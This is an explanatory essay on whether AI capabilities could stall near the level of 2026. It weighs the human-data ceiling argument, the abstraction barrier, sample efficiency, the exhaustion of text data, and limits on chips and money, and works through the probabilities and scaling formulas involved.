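# Whether AI progress could stall near today's level and delay superintelligence for a long time

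## What a wall near today's level would mean

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says that many of the largest AI organisations now treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, as a target for the next decade. Superintelligence would be a system far more capable than the best humans across almost all such tasks. Some people expect progress to stop, or nearly stop, at about the level of today's best systems. Their best-known reason is that these systems learn from human work and so cannot get far beyond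 it. If they are right, superintelligence could be many years away.

### Walls, slowdowns and pauses

A capability wall is an obstacle that stops or nearly stops improvement in the best AI systems despite continued effort. A plateau is the flat stretch that a wall would produce in measurements of ability.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. All three estimates are uncertain, and so is their product. By this measure, a wall would mean that the next tenfold increase in effective compute would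 add almost no new ability.

In a slowdown, each increase in resources would still bring some progress, but less than the previous increase did, or after a longer wait. The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion* summarises two arguments of this kind. The writer Ramez Naam holds that AI research has diminishing returns, so faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. Neither argument implies a wall. If progress ran at half speed, a goal five years away would take ten years to reach, whereas at a wall the time needed can't be estimated until somebody finds a way past. The border between the two is vague, since a severe enough slowdown would nearly stop progress.

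A deliberate pause differs from a wall or a slowdown in that developers could build more capable systems but choose not to. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called on all the leading laboratories to slow development voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Newspapers also call this a slowdown, but it counts as a pause here because it would be voluntary. The distinction also affects how to read a flat chart. Anthropic uses some models internally that it has not released, so the abilities of public systems could level off for a while even if progress had not hit a wall.

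A wall would not freeze everything else, either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithmic gains alone cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Feats that only a rich laboratory can now afford would become cheap, even if no system ever managed a harder one. (This assumes that efficiency keeps improving, which a wall caused by a shortage of ideas might also prevent.)

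### Three questions and their product

For a wall near today's level to cause a long delay, the answer to each of these questions must be yes:

1. Is there a wall somewhere between today's systems and superintelligence?
2. If there is, does it stand near the present level?
3. If it stands there, does it hold for many years?

The probability of the whole is the product of the three:

P(long delay from a near wall) = P(wall) × P(near, given a wall) × P(lasts, given a near wall)

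Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wall is 60% likely, that any wall has a 40% chance of being near today's level, and that a near wall has a 30% chance of lasting. The chance of a lasting wall near today's level is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072, or about 7%, even though none of the three probabilities is very low. The other 93% consists of a 40% chance of no wall, a 36% chance of a wall further up, and about a 17% chance of a near wall that gives way within a few years. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 80% for the whole claim to reach even odds.

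Splitting any claim into three parts and multiplying their probabilities gives a lower number than any of the parts, so the low product is not an argument by itself. The estimate depends on the three numbers, and each is conditional on the one before. For example, someone who believes in a wall because models learn from human work should expect that wall at human level. For that person, 40% is too low for the second number, and raising it to 80% doubles the product to about 14%. The third number also has to describe the kind of wall that the first two answers assumed. A wall caused by a shortage of money would end when money returned, while a wall caused by a flaw in the whole approach would end only when somebody found another approach.

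The chance of a long delay from all causes is higher than 7%, because a slowdown, a pause or a wall at a more advanced level could also delay superintelligence for a long time.

### How developers make and run a model

Whether human work sets a limit depends on where it enters, and it enters differently at each step.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text and other data and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters (billions of internal numbers) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole collection. Nearly all the information at this stage comes from humans, in books, websites, scientific articles and code, though developers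 mix in some synthetic data, which AI systems produced. The resulting model can continue a text as its likely author would have, whether that author was good or bad at mathematics.

The next step is fine-tuning on examples. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now from a much smaller set of exemplary answers to questions and requests. People write these answers or select them from a model's drafts. The quality of the human contribution matters more than its quantity, because the model learns from the examples which author to sound like, out of the many it can imitate.

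In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. In another, the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program computes it reliably, for instance by running tests on code or checking a proof. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1's training method compares groups of the model's own outputs against fixed rules and needs no labelled data.

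Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, training uses these differences to push the model towards attempts like the successes and away from attempts like the failures. No human wrote the two successful attempts, but people supplied the problem and the checking rule, and the model got its habits from pretraining. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

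This version of RL also needs a way to check answers, which not every field has. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

After training, a model uses test-time compute, which is the computation it spends while answering, on long chains of reasoning or on many attempts at once. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, then the probability that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This helps only if something can identify the successful attempt. At this stage, people supply the request and the documents and tools the model consults, but no new examples to learn from. However, the model's output can be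 used to train the next model. Genewein and colleagues think that this is plausibly already happening, and that data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world may make up for a shortage of good human data.

The human share is largest in the first step and shrinks after that. The argument from human data amounts to the claim that the later steps cannot take a model far beyond what it gained from the first.

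### The present level

In November 2026 the best systems were above expert level in parts of mathematics and below it in research judgment. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct a day later. Claude's share of the work is known from Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the research towards a promising approach and Claude made rapid progress near the end, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Also on 20 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published results from work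 that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Everyday research engineering falls in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

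The present level is therefore a profile of abilities that vary by field. Performance is even weaker in physical work, where Stanford HAI, using data from early 2026, puts robots' success rate at real household tasks at 12%. If progress hit a wall near here, systems might improve a little in each field, but they would not become reliably expert in all of them. There is no agreed cut-off for "near", and people who look at the same profile disagree about what is missing from it. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang has a commercial interest in that view, and it fits poorly with the failed evaluation designs, unless a sense of which experiment is worth running counts as know-how.

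### How far away superintelligence is

How much progress a wall near today's level would prevent depends on how superintelligence is defined. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They set a far higher bar for superintelligence, or ASI, which must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups, perhaps working ten times faster. At that speed, it would match at least 100,000 person-years of expert work in about a year. The ASI may itself be a collective, made up of millions of copies of a model.

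The same report mentions a less demanding standard. A system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be superintelligent, since no single person is expert in everything. Today's systems mostly lack the breadth and reliability to meet this standard, but they are much further from meeting the higher one. The Riemann proof does not change that. It settled a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but it is one problem, in a field where a program can check every step, and a person steered the work.

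Whether a forecast counts as pessimistic can depend on the standard used. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, but that this will not make them "dramatically different in nature". He expects no stall, but he does not expect this progress to lead to general superintelligence.

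The standard for superintelligence also changes the three numbers. A wall at the level of the best experts in every field would block the demanding kind of superintelligence but leave the modest kind within reach. The demanding standard therefore adds places where a wall could stand, which raises the first probability, say from 0.6 to 0.8. Some of those extra walls are far from today's level, so the second probability falls, say from 0.4 to 0.3. The product is 0.24 in both cases, because the chance of a wall near today's level cannot depend on how we define superintelligence. The definition does change how much work remains once such a wall gives way, and how many other obstacles could still appear.

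## The case that human data sets the ceiling

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. It gives no reward for writing what a more intelligent being would have written instead, and many people who expect a wall near human level start from that fact. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models learn from things that people made, chiefly text.
2. A model that matches those products perfectly has met its training target in full.
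3. Nothing in the target rewards a model for going further.
4. So the ability of models levels off near the level of the authors.

### What the training target rewards

In pretraining, a perfect copy really is the best a model can do. Write p for the true pattern of human text, meaning the probability of each possible next token given everything before it, and q for the model's predictions. The average loss, which training minimises, is then

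loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove, since an author might have chosen a different word. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions, q, are from the actual distribution of the text, p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any difference between them increases the loss, even if it makes the model's predictions more truthful.

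Suppose 70% of the people who write about some question give the wrong answer and 30% give the right one. A model that copies those proportions has an average loss of 0.61 on the answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of 3.23, so training pushes it back towards the common wrong answer. Context can reduce this effect, because a model can learn that textbooks are right more often than forum posts, and fine-tuning can then train it to write like a textbook. But if nobody has ever given the right answer, there is no kind of author the model could imitate to produce it.

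The ceiling is higher than it first seems, because one model learns from every author. It could match both the best cardiologist and the best tax lawyer, and work faster than either. That would already be a superintelligence by the less demanding standard, so the argument counts only against the more demanding kind.

It also has two gaps. Even in pretraining, predicting human text perfectly could take more ability than writing it. The results table in a scientific paper depends on how the experiment came out, and a model that could predict the table from the description of the method would know more than the scientists did when they began. So the argument needs real models to level off long before their predictions are perfect. (In some experiments, models have also outperformed the people whose examples they learned from.)

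The larger gap is in the claim that models learn from human products, because in RL a model also learns from its own attempts. To cover modern systems, the argument must add either that RL only brings out what a model learned in pretraining or that RL works in too few fields to matter. With that addition, the argument predicts a hard stop at about the quality of the best human work, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling.

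### Diminishing returns on human text

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the approach to human text. Their main aim is to show that "meek" models, which developers train or run on small budgets, will come to rival the largest ones. They use a curve that earlier researchers fitted to many training runs:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the average loss per token, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant 1.7 is the entropy of the text, and the first term is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. A hundredfold increase in C multiplies that part by 100^(−0.155), or about 0.49.

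| Operations in training | Removable loss | Total loss | Gain from the last hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 2.55 | |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 0.43 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 10^28 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.05 |

A loss of 2.55 is equivalent to guessing among about 13 equally likely tokens. By the bottom row that number has fallen to 5.7, and it can never fall below 5.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each row takes two years, and each two-year period brings about half the improvement of the one before. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this happens because predicting human text takes a limited number of abilities, and larger models have only narrower and rarer ones left to learn. They expect test-time compute to have the same diminishing returns if, as some researchers suppose, it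 simply substitutes for training compute.

Each hundredfold increase removes about half of what is left, so the curve describes progress in prediction slowing but never stopping. Ability would plateau as a result only if it tracked the loss closely, and the evidence for that is mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Gundlach and colleagues find that scores follow an S-shaped curve as the loss falls, eventually levelling off. But the height of that plateau reflects their data, in which no model scored above 80%, and scores on any test must level off at full marks. On tasks that need several correct answers in a row, they find that large models keep their lead for longer. Small gains matter more on such tasks. For example, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% increases the chance of getting through fifty steps from 36% to about 60%.

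A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability, as the paper concedes, using elementary arithmetic as its example. Suppose sums make up one token in 10,000, and learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only about 0.0005. The bottom row of the table still has 0.05 of removable loss, enough for a hundred skills that each lower the loss as much as addition does.

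Another measure in the paper is how many tokens an ideal observer must read to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts human text better. This is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. It comes to six tokens for the models in the first two rows of the table and about fifty for those in the last two. The models become harder to tell apart, but fifty tokens is only two or three sentences.

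All of this assumes that the human text stays fixed while the models improve. Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for RL and synthetic data, which change what a model learns from. They write that with these, powerful systems can "far exceed humans and learn new kinds of skills", and they are unsure whether their model still applies. The exception now covers a large part of training. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often consist of synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in computing power. The curve is a good reason to expect less from pretraining alone, but it is weak evidence about whether the systems of 2026 face a ceiling.

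### The abstraction barrier

A loss curve also doesn't show which abilities a model would still lack when the curve levelled off. Genewein and colleagues discuss one candidate, in a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier. It holds that systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. The worry is older than language models. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already listed forming "abstractions and concepts" as a goal for machines. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, found that AI systems still almost entirely lacked the humanlike form of this ability.

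Genewein and colleagues credit the present version of this argument to one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) starts with how a living creature gets a concept such as red. The creature meets many red things, filters out their differences and keeps the stable core, which Lerchner holds must be something it feels. A program that sorts data into clusters also finds what the items have in common, but in his view it ends up with only a compressed address for them. People attach symbols to their concepts and write rules for handling the symbols, and he calls following those rules computation. On his account, the order is therefore physics, consciousness, concepts, computation, and there is no way back from the symbols to the experience. A person can combine the concepts of red and whale and imagine a flying red whale. An AI system, he says, simulates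 the rules of such combinations flawlessly but doesn't have the concepts being combined.

Lerchner's argument is about consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses it, also treats its target as the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Lerchner himself describes highly capable AGI as a sophisticated tool that feels nothing. A lack of feeling doesn't imply a limit on ability. If a program can simulate handling concepts without having any, it might also simulate discovering them, and a new law of physics would be just as useful if its discoverer had felt nothing.

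The limit on ability appears only in *From AGI to ASI*, and it needs its own argument. Genewein and colleagues argue that people extracted ideas such as force and causality from non-language data, by slowly proposing and testing models of the world. In their account, today's AI models pick up the finished ideas from text and have no mechanism for finding them from scratch. Lerchner argues in the other paper that cameras and robot arms would not make a program conscious, but *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, suggests that learning through interaction with the physical world may be the way past this limit on ability.

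### A model that knows nothing after Newton's youth

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern foundation model trained on the usual number of tokens, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

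The first step, finding the inverse-square law, is easier than it sounds. Suppose the library stops in 1680, seven years before Newton published his law of gravitation. It would contain Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. It would also contain Christiaan Huygens's 1673 work on circular motion, which in modern terms gives a circling body an acceleration of 4π²r/T² towards the centre. Replacing T² with r³ makes the acceleration proportional to r/r³, or 1/r², which is the inverse-square law. A model that only recombined existing ideas could plausibly find it.

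Newton's greater step was to treat a falling apple and the orbiting Moon as cases of one force that acts between all bodies. It is hard to say whether this was a new concept or a very good combination of old ones, but the hypothesis assumes that the two differ. If enough recombination can produce what later generations call a new concept, a model that is good at recombining faces no barrier.

General relativity is much further off, partly because physicists needed electromagnetism first, and they got it from experiments with instruments that nobody had in 1680. A brilliant person with only the same library would have failed too. People took 228 years to get from Newton's law to Einstein's theory, and they kept making new observations along the way. The thought experiment shows that a fixed body of text limits any reader. For AI to hit a wall at human level, a model with the same chance to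 experiment and build on its results would have to fail where people succeeded.

The argument depends on the premise that learning from finished concepts doesn't teach a system how to make new ones. This is plausible, since most writing presents ideas in their final form. But people have also left many notebooks, letters and papers in which they work an idea out, and a model might learn how to develop new concepts from those.

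Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which the same report quotes. Researchers would give an AI system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. Researchers could try something similar with models trained only on old texts.

Computers can form new concepts in at least one setting. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes research on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. The researchers found concepts in it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. On a far smaller scale, *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple RL agent that, by the paper's definition, forms abstract concepts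 and uses them in new situations. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that computation as such can't produce useful concepts. They don't refute the narrower claim about human text, because both systems learned by acting, and the rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of its small world.

### What the barrier predicts

Rising scores on benchmarks with known answers can't show whether such a barrier exists, because a model about to stop at human level and a model about to go far beyond it would both climb quickly to full marks. Genewein and colleagues are therefore right that fast progress towards human ability doesn't imply equally fast progress past it. They also say that models are probably mastering what people have already defined and can verify. The scores don't favour that explanation either, so "probably" is too strong. Their argument also risks becoming impossible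 to refute. If every result that people can verify counts as within human limits, no discovery that anyone could confirm would count against the hypothesis.

The report draws the line more clearly by using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, finding new possibilities within an existing way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, belong mostly to the first two kinds. A model that achieved the third without much human help would be good evidence against the barrier.

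On their account, the barrier could hold each AI system at about the level of AGI, apart from its superhuman speed and memory, while large groups of systems still went far beyond that level. Developers could run millions of copies that divide a problem among themselves. This works for problems that split into parts, but it is less clear why it would help systems form new concepts, which is the problem that defines the barrier. A million systems that lack this ability don't obviously gain it by talking to one another. A group might become extremely good at everything that existing concepts allow and still fall short of the demanding standard for superintelligence.

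Removing the barrier might cause another slowdown. A system that found new concepts in raw data would have to test them against the physical world, and some tests would have to wait for chemical reactions to finish. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit the growth of intelligence to the speed of experimental science. They present the whole barrier as an open research question.

### Learning from few examples

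Another argument for a ceiling, which doesn't depend on imitation, is that models need far more examples than people do. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years takes in about 330 million words. A large model might realistically train on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. Yet people adapt to unfamiliar work more easily. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng observes that a model trained on the entire public web still struggles to adopt certain writing styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably.

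Ng describes how developers make up for this. If a laboratory wants its model to handle a particular programming language or a niche of medicine, researchers find or generate a large amount of data on it, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. If they want the model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks. Each skill needs its own effort. This suggests a ceiling, because models would become excellent where data is plentiful or practice is easy to arrange, and stop improving elsewhere.

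The oldest and clearest figures on sample efficiency come from games. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II against itself to reach Grandmaster level, at least a thousand times more than a professional could play in a lifetime. But poor sample efficiency isn't always an obstacle. AlphaStar could play that much because a computer can run many games at once, and faster than people play them.

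Models' need for more examples than people matters in fields where nobody can generate extra practice material. Suppose a person learns to judge which large research programmes will succeed after following twenty of them, and a model needs a thousand times as many. The model then needs 20,000 completed programmes. If the field has only 2,000 on record, and each new one takes five years, extra computing power won't close the gap. In programming, by contrast, a laboratory could quickly generate 20,000 exercises and score them automatically. Work at the frontier of a field is the extreme case, since there may be no earlier examples to learn from.

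Recent measurements of sample efficiency are scarce, and tests of generalisation go out of date quickly. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that examples in a prompt may remind a model of ideas from its training rather than teach it new ones. It cites models' poor results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. That evidence no longer holds, because models have since solved nearly all of the original puzzles. The models' failure to design useful AI evaluations, which METR reported in November 2026, fits the argument better. But evaluation design also lacks a clear score to train on, so the cause could be a shortage of either examples or reliable feedback.

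On this view, progress would plateau unevenly, stopping in fields that have little data and continuing elsewhere. This would delay superintelligence only if models kept needing many examples to learn and further progress depended on the fields with little data. The second condition is plausible if choosing research directions is one of those fields. The first is weaker, because nobody has shown that large models must need so many examples. Human learning shows that a more efficient method exists, but researchers may not find it soon. Ng thinks AGI is more than a few years away, but he expects piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress even without a breakthrough.

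These arguments differ most clearly over mathematics. A program can check every proof, so a model can practise without new human examples. Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis is therefore consistent with the view that progress will stall only where data is scarce. It is also consistent with the abstraction barrier if the proof combines concepts mathematicians already had. It is hardest to reconcile with the simple argument from imitation, because no human author had written such a proof. Defenders of that argument would have to say that Alpöge's steering supplied what the model could not.

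## The case that present methods run out of inputs or ideas

AI progress could also stall for reasons unrelated to the level of human ability. Each generation of models has needed more text, computing power, money and research effort than the one before, and none of these can keep growing at recent rates for long. Some critics add that more of these inputs wouldn't be enough, because today's methods lack an ability that superintelligence would need.

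### When the text runs out

Larger models need more text to train efficiently. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much usable public text people have written, projects how much the largest training runs will use, and estimates the year in which those runs will use all of it.

To estimate the supply of text, they put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token at four bytes. Multiplying the pages by the bytes per page and dividing by four gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their own median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. Much of this text is poor, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance. But a model can be trained on good text several times, which they count as equivalent to having three to five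 times as much. If a fifth of the 440 trillion tokens is usable and repetition multiplies that by four, the supply is about 350 trillion. This is close to their published estimate of 300 trillion, which has a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They make two projections of demand and give them equal weight. One extends the historical trend, in which datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate it takes a little over four years to reach 400 trillion. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and developers get the most from a given amount of computation by using about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of C operations therefore calls for this many tokens:

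D = √(20C/6)

They expect the largest runs to reach 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028, for which the formula gives about 410 trillion tokens. The combined projection for when training will use all the available text has a median of 2028 and an 80% chance of falling between 2026 and 2032. Developers may train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. The date then moves to 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter, and to 2025 with a hundred times as many.

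In the original version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024. They moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm. The 2028 date could move for similar reasons.

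Even if their projection is right, Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop abruptly in 2028. Developers could keep enlarging their models without adding training text. The gain would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing power, or a little over three years of growth at the fourfold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs. After that, progress from this source would plateau. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to have found other data, or ways to learn from less of it, by then.

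Several of the obvious substitutes are small. If ten million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would produce about 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, if the law and the companies that own them allowed it. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the supply of data, but with data use growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the shortage by only about 15 months. Synthetic data is the main hope, because its supply grows with computing power.

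Later work mostly suggests that text is scarcer than the 2024 estimate implied. Many developers now build sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that these may need about 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens. That is more than Common Crawl, the largest open collection of web pages, held before 2023, even counting low-quality text.

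Repetition may also help less than Villalobos and colleagues assumed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) states that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". The researchers trained hundreds of models on repeated text and found that larger models overfit sooner, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that tokens derived from existing data lose value relative to fresh ones as scale increases. But the largest model in either study had a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The first study also found that strengthening a standard training penalty reduced overfitting by about 70%, so part of the problem is easy to fix.

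If text was already scarce by 2025, the effect on progress was mild. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson judges that more good web data would have made progress faster that year, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. Nobody can directly test how more data would have affected progress, but the contribution of new techniques counts against the idea that a shortage of text alone would stall progress.

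The replacement data is also scarce, because much of it depends on experts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for RL, told the publication that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". (Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.) Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks that much of what a model would need to learn about running AI research isn't written down, either because it is in people's heads or because it depends on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collection would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such problems would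 add up to several years of delay.

By Reed's argument, a slowdown would begin when developers have used up the expertise that is easy to buy, but they may not be close to that point. Lambert writes that many researchers think a lot of the RL material they buy is bad, and that its faults are clearly fixable. If so, the same experts could provide much better data.

### Chips and money

Computing power is growing quickly but has definite limits. *AI scaling*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Villalobos and several of his co-authors worked, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories are expanding faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared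 with $433 million in all of 2023.

The laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the world's total only while other companies hold most of the chips. If a laboratory started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in about five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that, once the top laboratories have a much larger share, their growth will depend on total chip production. Speeding up production would be hard because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

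Spending can't quadruple every year for long either. Anthropic's is now close to $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring it to $640 billion, and six would bring it to about $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. So the growth rate must fall within six years, and probably well before that. The large cloud companies' capital spending was already on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But a study of Anthropic's expansion listed on the same page finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

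Two physical limits, the length of training runs and the time needed for construction, come sooner than the purely financial one. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and the largest will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fourfold to just under threefold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the wait for the next expansion, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

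Chip shortages have already held back one method of improving AI while progress continued through others, although those need chips too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the growth of pretraining runs slowed because companies ran out of chips and found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. It calls the slowdown a pause rather than a halt.

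### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how long a compute slowdown would delay progress. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

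In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments, E. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Suppose also that a 1% increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

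growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

An appendix to the paper puts γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. A tenfold increase in computing power would then lengthen the time horizon nearly eightfold, including the algorithmic progress that the extra experiments bring. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. (It falls by about 45% if the model also counts the work of human researchers and their number keeps growing.)

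Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would complete month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. For example, if growth halves two years from now, a goal that was four years away slips by two years, and one that was ten years away slips by eight.

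The assumption that γ is constant matters a lot. They tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well, but the largest models fell somewhat below it. Part of the shortfall disappeared when they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. If the rest is real, returns to compute are falling, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

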